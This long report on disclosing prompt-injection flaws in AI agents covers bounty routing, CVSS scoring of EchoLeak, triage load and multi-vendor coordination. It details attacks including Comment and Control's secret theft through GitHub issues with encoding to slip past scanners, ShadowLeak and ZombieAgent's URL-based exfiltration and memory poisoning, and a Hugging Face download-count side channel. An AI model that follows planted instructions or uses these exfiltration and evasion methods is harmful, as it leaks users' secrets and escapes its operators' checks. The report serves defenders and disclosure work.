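OpenAI may move a report between its safety and security programmes depending on scope and ownership, which changes the possible reward. DIGIT gives the security programme's maximum as $100,000, well above the cap in the programme's older terms and the most the safety programme pays. An injection that exposes a missing authorisation check might qualify for either programme, so the finder should describe the failed check as well as the harm and ask which programme has the report.

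Routing a report between companies can take longer than the technical work. The security firm Tenable wanted to report that a file's name could carry a prompt injection into GitHub Copilot Chat. According to the timeline in *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, Tenable asked for a contact at GitHub on July 9, 2025. GitHub insisted on its HackerOne portal, which Tenable said it couldn't use. On August 6, four weeks after its first request, Tenable noticed that Copilot Chat had become open source and that its security file directed reports to Microsoft, which opened a case the same day. The vendor eventually concluded that the problem was not a security issue because an existing feature, Workspace Trust, should prevent it.

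### Rating one flaw with CVSS

CVSS turns an assessor's judgements about a flaw into a score. In version 3, as Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) explain in *Narratives Mislead*, the assessor chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and a fixed formula converts these values into a number. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, those up to 6.9 are Medium, those up to 8.9 are High, and higher scores are Critical. Under the terms of the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* from FIRST, the organisation that maintains the scale, anyone who publishes a score must also publish the chosen values, known as the vector. Readers can then see exactly where two assessors disagree.

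Microsoft and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave different severity ratings to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider obtain information over a network. On version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), Microsoft rated it 9.3 (Critical) and the NVD rated it 7.5 (High). Both ratings appear in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database.

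| Metric | What the assessor decides | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must be | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack needs conditions outside the attacker's control | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None | None |
| User interaction | Whether another person must do something | None | None |
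| Scope | Whether the attack crosses into a system under separate authority | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much information leaks | High | High |
| Integrity | How much data the attacker can alter | Low | None |
| Availability | How much the attacker can disrupt the service | None | None |

Scope accounts for most of the gap. Changing it alone raises the NVD's 7.5 to 8.6, and adding Microsoft's low integrity impact brings the score to 9.3. Scope fits an agent badly because it is hard to say where one system ends. The same flaw can defensibly be seen as staying inside one system, if Copilot and the user's files are counted together, or as crossing a boundary, if the language model and the files are counted as separate systems.

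Both assessors chose "None" for user interaction, but this metric is also hard to apply to agents. The cake invitation works only after the calendar's owner asks the assistant about Friday, which is an ordinary use of the assistant. Counting such a question as interaction would lower Microsoft's score for EchoLeak from 9.3 to 8.2.

A "Low" attack complexity rating implies that an attacker can expect repeatable success, and the metric has no obvious value for an attack that works three times in ten. Changing the rating to "High" would reduce Microsoft's score to 7.5, the same score the NVD gave for different reasons.

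CVSS 4.0 handles some of this better. It divides user interaction into passive and active kinds, and passive interactions are typically involuntary, according to Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming*. An ordinary question to an assistant fits the passive kind reasonably well. CVSS 4.0 also replaces scope with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and any systems affected afterwards, though the assessor still has to decide which is which. According to Debricked's *The CVSS score gets updated to CVSS v4.0*, a new metric called attack requirements covers conditions that force an attacker to try several times. But its only values are "None" and "Present", so attacks with 10% and 60% success rates could receive the same rating.

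Two studies suggest, though not conclusively, that CVSS separates AI attacks poorly. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three other methods to 56 attacks on language models and found that scores barely varied between types of attack. They used language models to help with the ratings, which may explain some of the similarity. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined malicious skills, which are add-on packages for agents. The mean CVSS 4.0 score was 3.57 for skills containing prompt injections and 1.84 for those that exposed data, both low for software written to do harm. The study attributes the data-exposure figure to scoring skills without running them, so a person who saw a skill send out a customer's files would presumably score it higher.

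### Vendors' own guides and a scale for agents

Vendors can avoid some of these arguments by rating the result of the attack. Microsoft (2023) announced a severity guide for AI systems to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework. In the guide, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if the attacker can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on their behalf without any user interaction. If the user has to click something, the rating falls to Important. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft treats the injection as a content issue and assesses it separately.

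EchoLeak is also rated Critical under Microsoft's guide, assuming no user interaction. The cake invitation might be too, if renaming a meeting counts as a privileged action. CVSS 3.1 gives the cake flaw 5.3 if the assessor chooses no user interaction, unchanged scope and a low integrity impact, so it distinguishes a prank from the theft of someone's files better than the guide does. Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation and calls the guide a guideline, so its staff can make the same distinction. 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, rates prompt injection anywhere from Low to High.

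OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has proposed a scale specifically for agents, the Agentic AI Core Vulnerability Scoring System. It starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds part of the distance to 10, depending on what the agent can do. The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, including its autonomy, tools, memory and unpredictability. The calculation has two steps:

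Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

Final score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or absent protections to 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose the cake flaw has a CVSS 4.0 score of 5.0 and the assistant's factors add up to 5. With a working demonstration, the uplift is 5 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 2.4. If the assistant has no effective protection, the final score is 7.4, which moves the flaw from Medium to High. OWASP reasons that the same flaw can do more damage in an agent that acts by itself than in a program that only displays text.

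Unpredictability adds a full point to that sum. If the assistant behaved the same way every time, the score would be 6.9 and the flaw would remain Medium. Random behaviour may therefore keep a report out of OpenAI's programme, which considers how often an attack works, yet raise its severity on OWASP's scale, which considers how variable the agent is. OWASP's formula leaves out the measured success rate, which is probably the most useful number in the report.

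OWASP also tells assessors to consider every connected system that a compromised agent could reach, while Feng and colleagues argue that CVSS impact ratings should reflect only what a report substantiates. These approaches could give very different scores for an agent connected to email, files and a payment system. A vendor could avoid the conflict by scoring the demonstrated harm and listing the other connected systems separately. That would also make it easier to see when new evidence justifies a higher score. Anthropic did something like this with Guan's report. It raised the score from 9.3 to 9.4 after asking whether the technique could also steal more sensitive data, such as GitHub access tokens, and confirming that it could.

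### The load on triage teams

Two kinds of report have become more common and are easily confused. The first describes flaws in AI products. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why bounty programmes reject reports, cites HackerOne's October 2025 announcement of a 210% rise in AI vulnerability reports. In the second, someone used AI to find the flaw or write the report, and the flaw may be in any software. A report on the cake invitation belongs to both kinds if a chatbot drafted the report.

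The CVE Program's July forum was mainly about the second kind. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered, and 49% of those who answered a question about their work said they received or validated reports. Some participants said report volumes had grown at least tenfold. Participants complained of duplicates, false positives and bug reports with no security impact, and many described backlogs and burnout. Prompt attacks appeared only in a short list of new risks, so the forum is poor evidence of how many prompt-injection reports vendors receive, but it does suggest that many of the teams handling such reports are already overloaded.

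The poll was also informal. The organisers called it a beta test, and people who are struggling with reports may be more likely to attend a forum about them. Most participants saw more noise, but some said that recent reports had better demonstrations and clearer writing. Several noted that obviously bad AI-written reports were disappearing and that wrong ones now looked professional. Wrong reports therefore take longer to reject, because staff can't rely on bad prose as a warning.

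The damage is clearer at the open-source project curl, though curl is not an AI product either. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025, curl's maintainers identified about 20% of bounty submissions as low-quality AI output, and only about 5% of reports were valid. In January 2026, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced that curl would end its bounty programme to remove the incentive for poorly supported reports.

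Even a competent AI tool can create extra work because its findings vary from run to run. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of an image-processing library by the same AI agent. One run flagged 131 locations as faulty and another flagged 147, and one of the runs reported ten locations that no other run did. Two finders using the same tool could therefore send a vendor different lists that mostly overlap, and the vendor's staff would have to work out which entries are new.

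The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* puts more of this work on the sender. AI companies that join must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding and check for duplicates. The pilot covers flaws that AI companies find in other people's software, but the same requirements would suit prompt-injection reports if the evidence also included the number of attempts and successes.

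Vendors can also use AI to help with triage, though rating severity is a risky first use. Feng and colleagues asked eight language models to score 240 bounty reports whose severity ratings vendors and finders had already agreed on. With prompting alone, the models rated at most 49.6% of reports correctly, while always answering "Medium" would have been correct for 39.2%. Every set-up overestimated the severity of at least 45% of the reports. When given a worked example, no model identified more than one of the 25 Low reports.

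Those eight models are now old, but a stronger one made a similar mistake in a small follow-up test. It gave a score of 6.1 to a report that users could change an email address without a password, on the assumption that an attacker could take over the account. When the researchers separated what the reporter claimed from what testing had shown, the same model gave 4.2. The two published human ratings disagreed for three of the four reports in the follow-up test, so they were a weak standard for judging the model.

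At the CVE forum, Erick Galinkin of Nvidia recommended having models assess each CVSS metric against its definition instead of asking for a number. In Feng's study, however, step-by-step instructions of this kind raised GPT-4o's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Galinkin also warned that an attacker can manipulate a model used for triage. This is a particular danger with prompt-injection reports, because a good one contains text that has already hijacked an AI agent. A vendor who gives such a report to an AI assistant should make sure the assistant has no access to email, internal tickets or the bounty payment system.

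## Telling many vendors about one pattern

Suppose the company behind the calendar assistant verifies the report about the cake invitation, adds a confirmation step and pays the finder. Other companies also make assistants that read invitations, and their security teams still don't know about the attack. The finder has to decide whether to tell them, and has to check whether the bounty terms allow it.

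### Why a pattern works in agents that share no code

Agents that do the same job usually read the same kinds of text and have similar permissions, whoever built them. A calendar assistant has to read invitation descriptions because people put agendas there, and needs permission to edit the calendar because customers want it to move meetings. The models come from different companies, but they all receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Someone who works out the cake trick on one assistant has therefore done much of the work of attacking another.

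*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025; since updated with newer models) measured how widely one pattern works in assistants that read and send email. The attacker's message imitates a technical notice from the mail system, such as a storage error, and presents the harmful action as the fix. The model doesn't have to abandon the user's request, since the action looks like a step towards completing it. This worked in 73.5% of 480 controlled trials, while older templates that openly told the model to do something else worked at most 8.1% of the time.

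The team then attacked 63 real email applications. Testing each one with six models and ten mail services would have required 3,780 combinations, so they kept Gmail and varied the model, then kept GPT-5.2 and varied the mail service. They counted the attempts until the first success, and eventually succeeded against every set-up. The average ranged from 1.4 attempts with DeepSeek-V3.2 to 2.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so attacking the more resistant model took roughly one extra email.

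The study's total of 870 set-ups appears to double-count the 63 that combined GPT-5.2 with Gmail, though this doesn't affect the result. Some of the applications may share a framework (ready-made code for connecting a model to tools), so the 63 cases probably aren't all independent.

A pattern can also keep working for a long time. In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got OpenHands, an open-source agent, to install malicious software. According to Willison's *The Summer of Johann*, Rehberger had used the same attack on Anthropic's Claude Computer Use ten months earlier.

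*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) explains that the flaws Elad Meged found in the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all belonged to one class. The three vendors released mitigations, but eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) warns that organisations with similar default configurations may still be at risk. Customers who have set up their own agents may therefore also need to hear about a pattern.

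A finder still has to test each product, because some agents resist patterns that work on others. Willison (2026) describes an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the testing firm Trajectory Labs. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides whether to allow each action. Later that month, Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time, but the attack relied more on a booby-trapped file than on planted instructions.

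### "Comment and Control"

Aonan Guan's first report of the pattern that worked on three companies' coding agents came six months before the public could read about it.

The agents run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when something happens in a code repository. A project's owner might have an agent review every pull request (a proposed change to the code) or respond to every issue (usually a bug report or a request). The agent can access some of the project's secrets, such as a key for a paid model or a token that allows changes to the code.

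*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes an attacker who writes instructions in a pull request title or issue text. The harness puts that text into the prompt, the model runs a command that reveals the secrets, and the agent posts the output where the attacker can read it. "Comment and control" is a pun on "command and control", the outside server that attackers normally use to direct hijacked machines. This attack doesn't need one because GitHub carries the messages in both directions.

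The attack works only if outsiders' contributions can reach an agent that holds secrets. By default, GitHub Actions withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks, but some repository owners override this. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that a successful attacker can hide the evidence by changing the pull request's title to something dull and deleting the agent's comment.

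Guan began with Anthropic's tool, then worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University to try the method on the other two.

| Agent | Reported | Bounty paid | Amount | Vendor's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | October 17, 2025 | November 25, 2025 | $100 | Blocked one command; told customers to use the tool only on trusted pull requests |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | October 29, 2025 | January 20, 2026 | $1,337 | Added protective wording to the system prompt |
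| GitHub's Copilot agent | February 8, 2026 | March 4, 2026 | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

The exact dates come from Black & White Path's *Prompt Injection Threat*, a republished summary, so they deserve some caution. They match the months Lyons gives for Anthropic's case and GitHub's payment. VibecodedThis, in *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, puts Google's resolution between October and November 2025. If that is right, January 20 is only the date of the payment. The Next Web described the amount of that payment as undisclosed, but Guan's own post, Lyons and SecurityWeek all give it.

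Copilot was the hardest of the three to attack. Guan hid the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so that the project's owner would assign the issue to Copilot without seeing them. As added protection, GitHub removed secrets from the environment where the agent ran commands, scanned the agent's changes for anything that looked like a secret, and restricted network connections. Guan found the secrets in a neighbouring program, encoded them so that the scanner didn't recognise them, and sent them out through GitHub itself, which the network rules had to allow.

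GitHub dismissed the report as a known issue, then reopened it after Guan sent evidence from the agent's code that GitHub had designed the environment to prevent this kind of theft. Black & White Path lists a fix on March 4. GitHub claimed less in its reply to Guan, calling the exposure a known consequence of the current design.

GitHub runs the platform that carried all three attacks, but it received Guan's report 114 days after he reported to Anthropic. The published accounts don't show whether Anthropic or Google contacted GitHub in the meantime. Anthropic's fix, which blocked one particular command, appeared in the tool's code 75 days before GitHub received its report, so attackers following the code could have noticed the change and asked why it was made.

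When Guan published his post on April 15, 2026, none of the vendors had assigned a CVE ID or issued an advisory. He told Lyons that some customers were still using a vulnerable version. He also expected the pattern to work on agents connected to Slack, the project-tracking service Jira, email and deployment systems. As far as the accounts show, the makers of those agents learned about the pattern from the post, at the same time as any attackers who read it.

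### Sixty-seven reports about email agents

Wu's team reported its email pattern to 67 vendors, the makers of four agent frameworks and of all 63 applications in the test. All four framework makers formally acknowledged the risk, but only 18 (29%) of the application makers did. The reports led to 16 CVE IDs. The researchers describe the remaining reports as under review or awaiting repair, and the flaws were still unfixed when the team published.

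A small company may read a warning and never reply, so the 29% figure doesn't show how many vendors read the report. An acknowledgement also means little for users if the product stays the same. Four frameworks are too few to prove that framework makers respond better, but it is sensible to contact framework makers first because a fix to a framework could protect many of the applications built on it.

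Wu and colleagues published the pattern but withheld the vendors' names, the CVE IDs and the full payloads. This makes it harder to attack a particular product, but it also means customers cannot check whether the team tested their assistant. They should probably assume it is vulnerable, because the attack worked on every application in the study.

Publishing the study also helps vendors outside the 67, although attackers can read it too. These vendors can test their own products, and the study describes a defence that stopped all 480 trial attacks by checking with the mail provider whether the claimed fault was real.

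### Ways to reach every affected vendor

A finder can write to each vendor separately or ask someone else to notify them. The choice affects how quickly vendors find out and how many people could leak the details.

| Route | Who learns what | When | How it can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reports from the finder | Each vendor learns about its own product and perhaps nothing about the others | When the finder has a report ready for that vendor | One vendor's visible repair gives away the method |
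| A coordinator such as CERT/CC | The coordinator sees the whole report, and the vendors it invites see a common description | At roughly the same time, after the coordinator has found the right contacts | Any invited vendor talks or publishes early |
| A shared embargo list | Every member learns about every report, including members whose products are safe | As soon as someone writes to the list | Any member talks, or an attacker breaks into one member's mailbox |
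| A common flaw report relayed to developers | Every developer the relay considers affected receives the same structured report | Soon after the finder submits it | Any recipient talks, or an attacker steals the relay's collection of open reports |

Separate reports let the finder decide who knows what, and each may earn a bounty. But they are slow, because vendors such as GitHub want a working demonstration, and a finder may have to build a complete attack on each product before telling its vendor. The work that the Copilot attack took may explain some of the delay in Guan's report to GitHub.

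Confidentiality terms can also make it harder to warn other vendors. A finder bound by Anthropic's terms can still warn a second vendor by describing only the pattern and that vendor's own product, without explaining where the idea came from.

A finder who uses a coordinator writes only one report. In VINCE, CERT/CC's platform, the coordinator opens a case and invites vendors, who can read the report and discuss it with one another. The vendors can agree on a date and avoid surprising each other with a patch. This would have been useful in Guan's case between October and February.

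Knowing which vendors to include is difficult because nobody keeps a complete register of agents that read calendar invitations, and any list would soon be out of date. A coordinator could begin with the makers of the largest products and of common frameworks, then ask each of them who else should know.

Akrites, a newer Linux Foundation project whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, may help with shared components and abandoned code. It coordinates the repair and disclosure of flaws in critical open-source software. Resilient Cyber describes its plan for a shared response team and a "maintainer of last resort" for abandoned packages. A flaw in a widely used calendar connector might qualify, but a hobbyist's small agent probably isn't critical enough, and a pattern with no specific piece of faulty code may not fit at all.

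An embargo list saves time because its members have already agreed to its rules. The best-known example in ordinary software is linux-distros, a private mailing list for organisations that distribute Linux, which limits embargoes to 14 days. Agent vendors could set up a similar list, though they would have to decide who could join. Admitting only large companies would probably leave out most of the 63 email applications, but if they admitted any vendor, an attacker could join by releasing a small agent.

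Even a small leak can end an embargo. In October 2026, the identifiers of two serious flaws in the programming language PHP began circulating online two days before a fix was due. The leak included no technical details, and the severity score that circulated with the identifiers was wrong. As Willison recounts, the PHP project brought its announcement forward and released the fix a day early. About half an hour after the announcement, one of the security firms that had reported the flaws mistakenly published a video of its attack. Copies spread and helped other people develop working attacks before the fix came out.

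Attackers may need even less than that. Willison also reports that Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the OCaml programming language, found that AI coding agents could turn a slight hint into a working attack. Madhavapeddy's website received probes for a newly discussed flaw about ten minutes after a patch became public.

Both cases concern ordinary software, and a prompt-injection pattern may be even harder to keep secret. One sentence can reveal the cake trick, and writing the invitation takes no programming skill. Once Wu's team had the pattern, it used a language model to write its payloads automatically. But someone who overheard only that "hidden text in issues" worked on coding agents would still have had to get past GitHub's three protections. A leaked pattern is most dangerous to products with few defences, and the vendors of those products may also be the hardest to reach.

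*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., March 2025) proposes that anyone who finds a flaw in a general-purpose AI system fill in a standard report, which a central body would pass to the developers and other parties that the flaw might affect. One reason it gives is that some jailbreaks work on several providers' systems. The same argument applies to the cake trick, and a standard report would save the finder from explaining it differently to every company.

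A relay would need someone to judge which developers a pattern affects, which is as hard as it is for a coordinator. Its records would also be valuable to attackers, because every open report would describe a method that some products hadn't yet defended against. The relay could reduce this risk by deleting payloads after delivery or never collecting them.

Whichever route the finder takes, the shared message can leave out the payload. For the cake pattern, it could explain that text in an outsider's invitation may have no effect until the user asks about their schedule, and suggest a harmless edit to try. Each vendor could then test its own assistant. The finder would send full demonstrations only to the vendors of the products they attacked. A vendor with few security staff might struggle to build a test from the shared message alone, so the coordinator or the finder should be ready to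 help.

### What companies and governments share in private

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for large AI developers, has the best-documented private channel. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee that its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Participation is voluntary, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

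The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* includes jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from) among its examples. An injection pattern could count as an adversarial input, though the list doesn't name prompt injection. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, confirms that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. It also describes legal arrangements that protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within competition law, which rivals need before they can discuss their products' weaknesses. This channel could carry the cake pattern, but there is no public confirmation that it has carried any injection pattern.

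"Comment and Control" would have been a good occasion to use it, since Anthropic, Google and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, all belong to the Forum. GitHub called Guan's finding "known". It may have heard about the pattern through the Forum, or its own engineers may have noticed the weakness earlier, but the published accounts don't settle this. Even if the Forum had circulated the pattern, the makers of smaller agents would not have received it, because they aren't members.

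Governments have procedures for a wider group of companies. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a playbook for the companies, agencies and international partners in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (CISA, 2025). It explains how they can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities that involve AI systems, what protections apply, and what CISA does with the information. An injection pattern clearly falls within its scope, but the playbook's existence doesn't show that anyone has used it to share one.

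Companies may also hesitate for legal reasons. In mid-2026, CISA created ANCHOR-CI, a group of councils for sharing information about critical infrastructure (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). The new charter omits the liability protections that an earlier council gave its participants, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Without those protections, a vendor's lawyers could reasonably object to telling competitors and officials about an unrepaired flaw.

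The US government has also proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, modelled on the bodies through which banks and hospitals exchange warnings about attacks. President Trump's AI Action Plan gave the job jointly to the White House's cyber director, the homeland security department and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026, the centre could not yet share patterns with anyone. A CISA official told reporters that month that talks were continuing and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

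A finder who searches for the AI-ISAC may find another organisation with the same name. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced that organisation's launch with a webinar in October 2025. The organisation offers to share intelligence on threats from the undersea to outer space, but the announcement doesn't mention prompt injection.

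MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024. Organisations can submit accounts of attacks or failures, which MITRE anonymises and shares with contributors. This suits a company that discovers an injection attack on its own agent, but a researcher who has only tested an injection on their own calendar may not have an incident to submit. MITRE also runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, which includes indirect prompt injection. Any vendor can consult it without joining, but so can attackers, and a new pattern can't appear there until somebody is willing to make it public.

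## What counts as a fix and how long details stay private

The calendar vendor dealt with the cake invitation by adding a confirmation step. It could also have blocked the finder's exact sentence, trained its model to ignore instructions in invitations, or removed the assistant's permission to edit calendars. Vendors call all of these fixes, but some protect users much better than others. A finder who has agreed to wait for a fix before publishing should ask which kind the vendor plans.

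### Four remedies and what each leaves open

| Remedy | For the cake invitation | What an attacker can still do | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the payload | Reject invitations that contain the finder's sentence | Reword the sentence | Almost none |
| Train or filter against the pattern | Teach the model, or a separate filter, to disregard instructions in invitations | Find a style the training missed, or keep trying until one attempt works | The filter may reject some innocent invitations |
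| Close the route to harm | Ask the user before every calendar edit | Use an action that needs no confirmation | An extra click for each edit |
| Reduce permissions | Let the assistant read the calendar but not change it | Make the assistant give a false summary | The assistant can no longer move meetings |

Training against patterns stops simple attacks. *ShadowLeak*, a report by the security firm Radware, describes an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that compiles reports from the web and the user's own accounts. According to the report, the agent refused when a planted email openly asked it to send personal data to an outside address. It refused again when the researchers disguised the request as the user's own. They needed several more rounds of changes before the attack worked every time. Such training would probably defeat a casual attacker, but a patient one can test attacks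 on their own account for as long as they like.

A fix is easier to test when ordinary code blocks the attack route. In one repair to its GitHub tool, Anthropic restricted a command for viewing bug reports so that it accepts only a single report number. An agent under an attacker's control then can't hide a password in the request. Engineers can verify this without persuading a model to misbehave, but the check covers only that command.

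Reducing permissions is usually the strongest remedy, since a hijacked agent can't use access it doesn't have. Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026), an advisory for companies that use agents, recommends separating permission to read from permission to act. But it can be hard to reduce permissions far enough. Anthropic's documentation advised customers to let strangers trigger its GitHub agent only for narrow jobs such as labelling bug reports. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, points out that the permission needed for labelling also lets a hijacked agent edit or delete reports. The agent also needs a paid access key to run, which an attacker could steal.

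A good way to judge any of these fixes is to assume that the model follows all of the attacker's instructions, then work out what the harness would still let it do. Payload blocking and pattern training fail this test because they only try to keep the model from following those instructions. They can still reduce the number of successful attacks, but a vendor that relies on them alone shouldn't tell customers that the flaw is fixed.

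### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

In the ShadowLeak attack, the user connects Deep Research to Gmail and asks for a report on recent messages. One message from a stranger contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them: it finds personal details elsewhere in the mailbox, adds them to a web address the attacker controls, and opens that address. The request leaves from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer can't see it on its own network.

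Earlier attacks of this kind had leaked data by displaying an image in the user's browser, where OpenAI restricted which sites images could come from. Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses the agent itself could open.

Radware reported the problem on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on September 3. Radware (2025) announced the finding on September 18.

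OpenAI's fix stopped ChatGPT from adding to or otherwise changing a web address before opening it. Eight days after the announcement, Radware's Zvika Babo reported a way around this restriction. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the attacker supplies a set of ready-made addresses and the agent spells out the stolen text by choosing which ones to open. The restriction doesn't prevent this because the agent opens each address unchanged.

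If an agent can choose among N URLs, each request reveals at most log₂ N bits, and r requests reveal at most r × log₂ N. With one URL for each letter and digit and one for a space, N is 37 and each request reveals about 5.2 bits, or one character. Stealing a 30-character name and address then takes 30 requests, whereas ShadowLeak could do it in one. OpenAI's rule made the leak slower and easier to notice in OpenAI's logs. To stop the leak, OpenAI had to limit which URLs the agent could open, or how many, because a choice between just two URLs can reveal one bit per request.

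Babo also found a gap in how OpenAI separated memory from connected services such as Gmail. ChatGPT could not use its memory after it had used a connected service in the same conversation, but it could use memory first and the service afterward. A file that the user shared could therefore plant standing instructions in memory, which ChatGPT followed at the start of later conversations. This is an ordinary design mistake that can be corrected without solving prompt injection.

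Bugcrowd, the platform that received the report for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within four days. OpenAI fixed it 77 days later, on December 16. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* gives the same date for the fix, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* dates publication to January 8, 2026.

OpenAI responded by restricting which links the agent would open from emails, with an exception for well-known public addresses, according to Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. That page is only a news digest, so its details may be unreliable. If it is right, the new rule is considerably better than the old one, because attackers could no longer supply their own private addresses. They might still find a well-known site that publicly shows which of its pages someone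 has visited.

### Three rounds against Claude Code Action

Elad Meged of Novee found such a site in the last of his three rounds against Anthropic's GitHub agent, which Witts describes.

The agent's harness ran commands through 23 checks for hidden instructions. In the first attack, the checks treated one command option as harmless text, but the receiving program treated it as the name of another program to run, so the attacker could run any code. Anthropic removed the agent's access to the command line, and Meged then stole secrets using read commands that the harness approved automatically.

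His last attack used Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The harness had approved the whole site in advance, including any pages an attacker might create there. Hugging Face displays download counts, so a hijacked agent could leak a secret by choosing which files to download, and the attacker could read it from the counts. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163 as affected and rates the severity as Medium.

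The attacks became less powerful as the patches accumulated. Meged went from running any code he liked to extracting secrets through a download counter. But he told Help Net Security in July 2026 that each round was harder to detect, and the last one left no logs. A vendor could therefore reduce the damage from each attack and still be less likely to notice one.

Meged objects that paying a bounty for each bypass implies that the matter is closed, even when the same weak point remains. He doesn't blame careless engineering. He wants harnesses to check again when a later step uses the result, for example before publishing it.

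The other two vendors made broader changes. Google revised the rules for what its agent trusts when it runs unattended, even though this broke some customers' set-ups. OpenAI's workflow ran two stages in a shared workspace, so an attacker could alter a file in the first stage and the more privileged second stage would trust it. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository, according to eSecurity Planet, but customers with similar workflows had to change their own.

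Another team, Noma Labs, went through a shorter version of the same sequence with Claude Code's desktop application. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* describes how the team used a malicious web page to read a developer's files. Anthropic blocked the direct method, the team found an indirect one, and Anthropic released a more comprehensive fix. Getting past the preview's protections did not require prompt injection, so bypassed patches are not unique to language models.

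### Whether to report injections privately at all

Michael Bargury, co-founder and chief technology officer of Zenity, thinks private reporting is the wrong response to most successful injections. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he argues that vendors can't fix prompt injection, and that blocking one prompt gives users a false sense of security until somebody finds another, often on the same day. He argues that a successful injection shows the trade-off a vendor has made between power and risk, and that customers need to see it before they can decide whether to accept that trade-off.

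Bargury would treat injections like malware. Any general-purpose operating system can run a malicious program, so researchers don't report each new sample privately to Microsoft or Apple and wait for a fix. They share it quickly, usually as a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. They don't consider malware fixed because one hash is on a blocklist. Bargury reserves private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, where a vendor may have taken a risk without realising it. His company gives vendors 90 days, which is consistent with this position if its reports concern architecture.

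The comparison with malware is weakest on the most important point, which is whether defenders can share a way to recognise an attack without sharing the attack itself. A hash does this for a malware file. The hash of a prompt injection would be nearly useless, because changing one comma produces a different hash, and publishing the text gives readers the attack. Researchers also usually obtain malware because somebody has already used it, whereas Radware's email existed only in Radware's tests, as far as anyone has reported.

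Meged's focus on the harness supports a different view, that a product that sends private email to a stranger has a vulnerability whether the stranger used a forged password or persuasive text. The vendor can fix the product even if such text can still mislead the model.

Bargury and Meged would agree about the cake invitation once somebody had traced it to a missing confirmation step. An injection is harder to classify when nobody has found its cause yet. An outside finder may know only that data came out, and sometimes only the vendor's engineers can determine whether the architecture was at fault. This is a good reason to report privately first, since a finder can publish later but can't withdraw a published attack.

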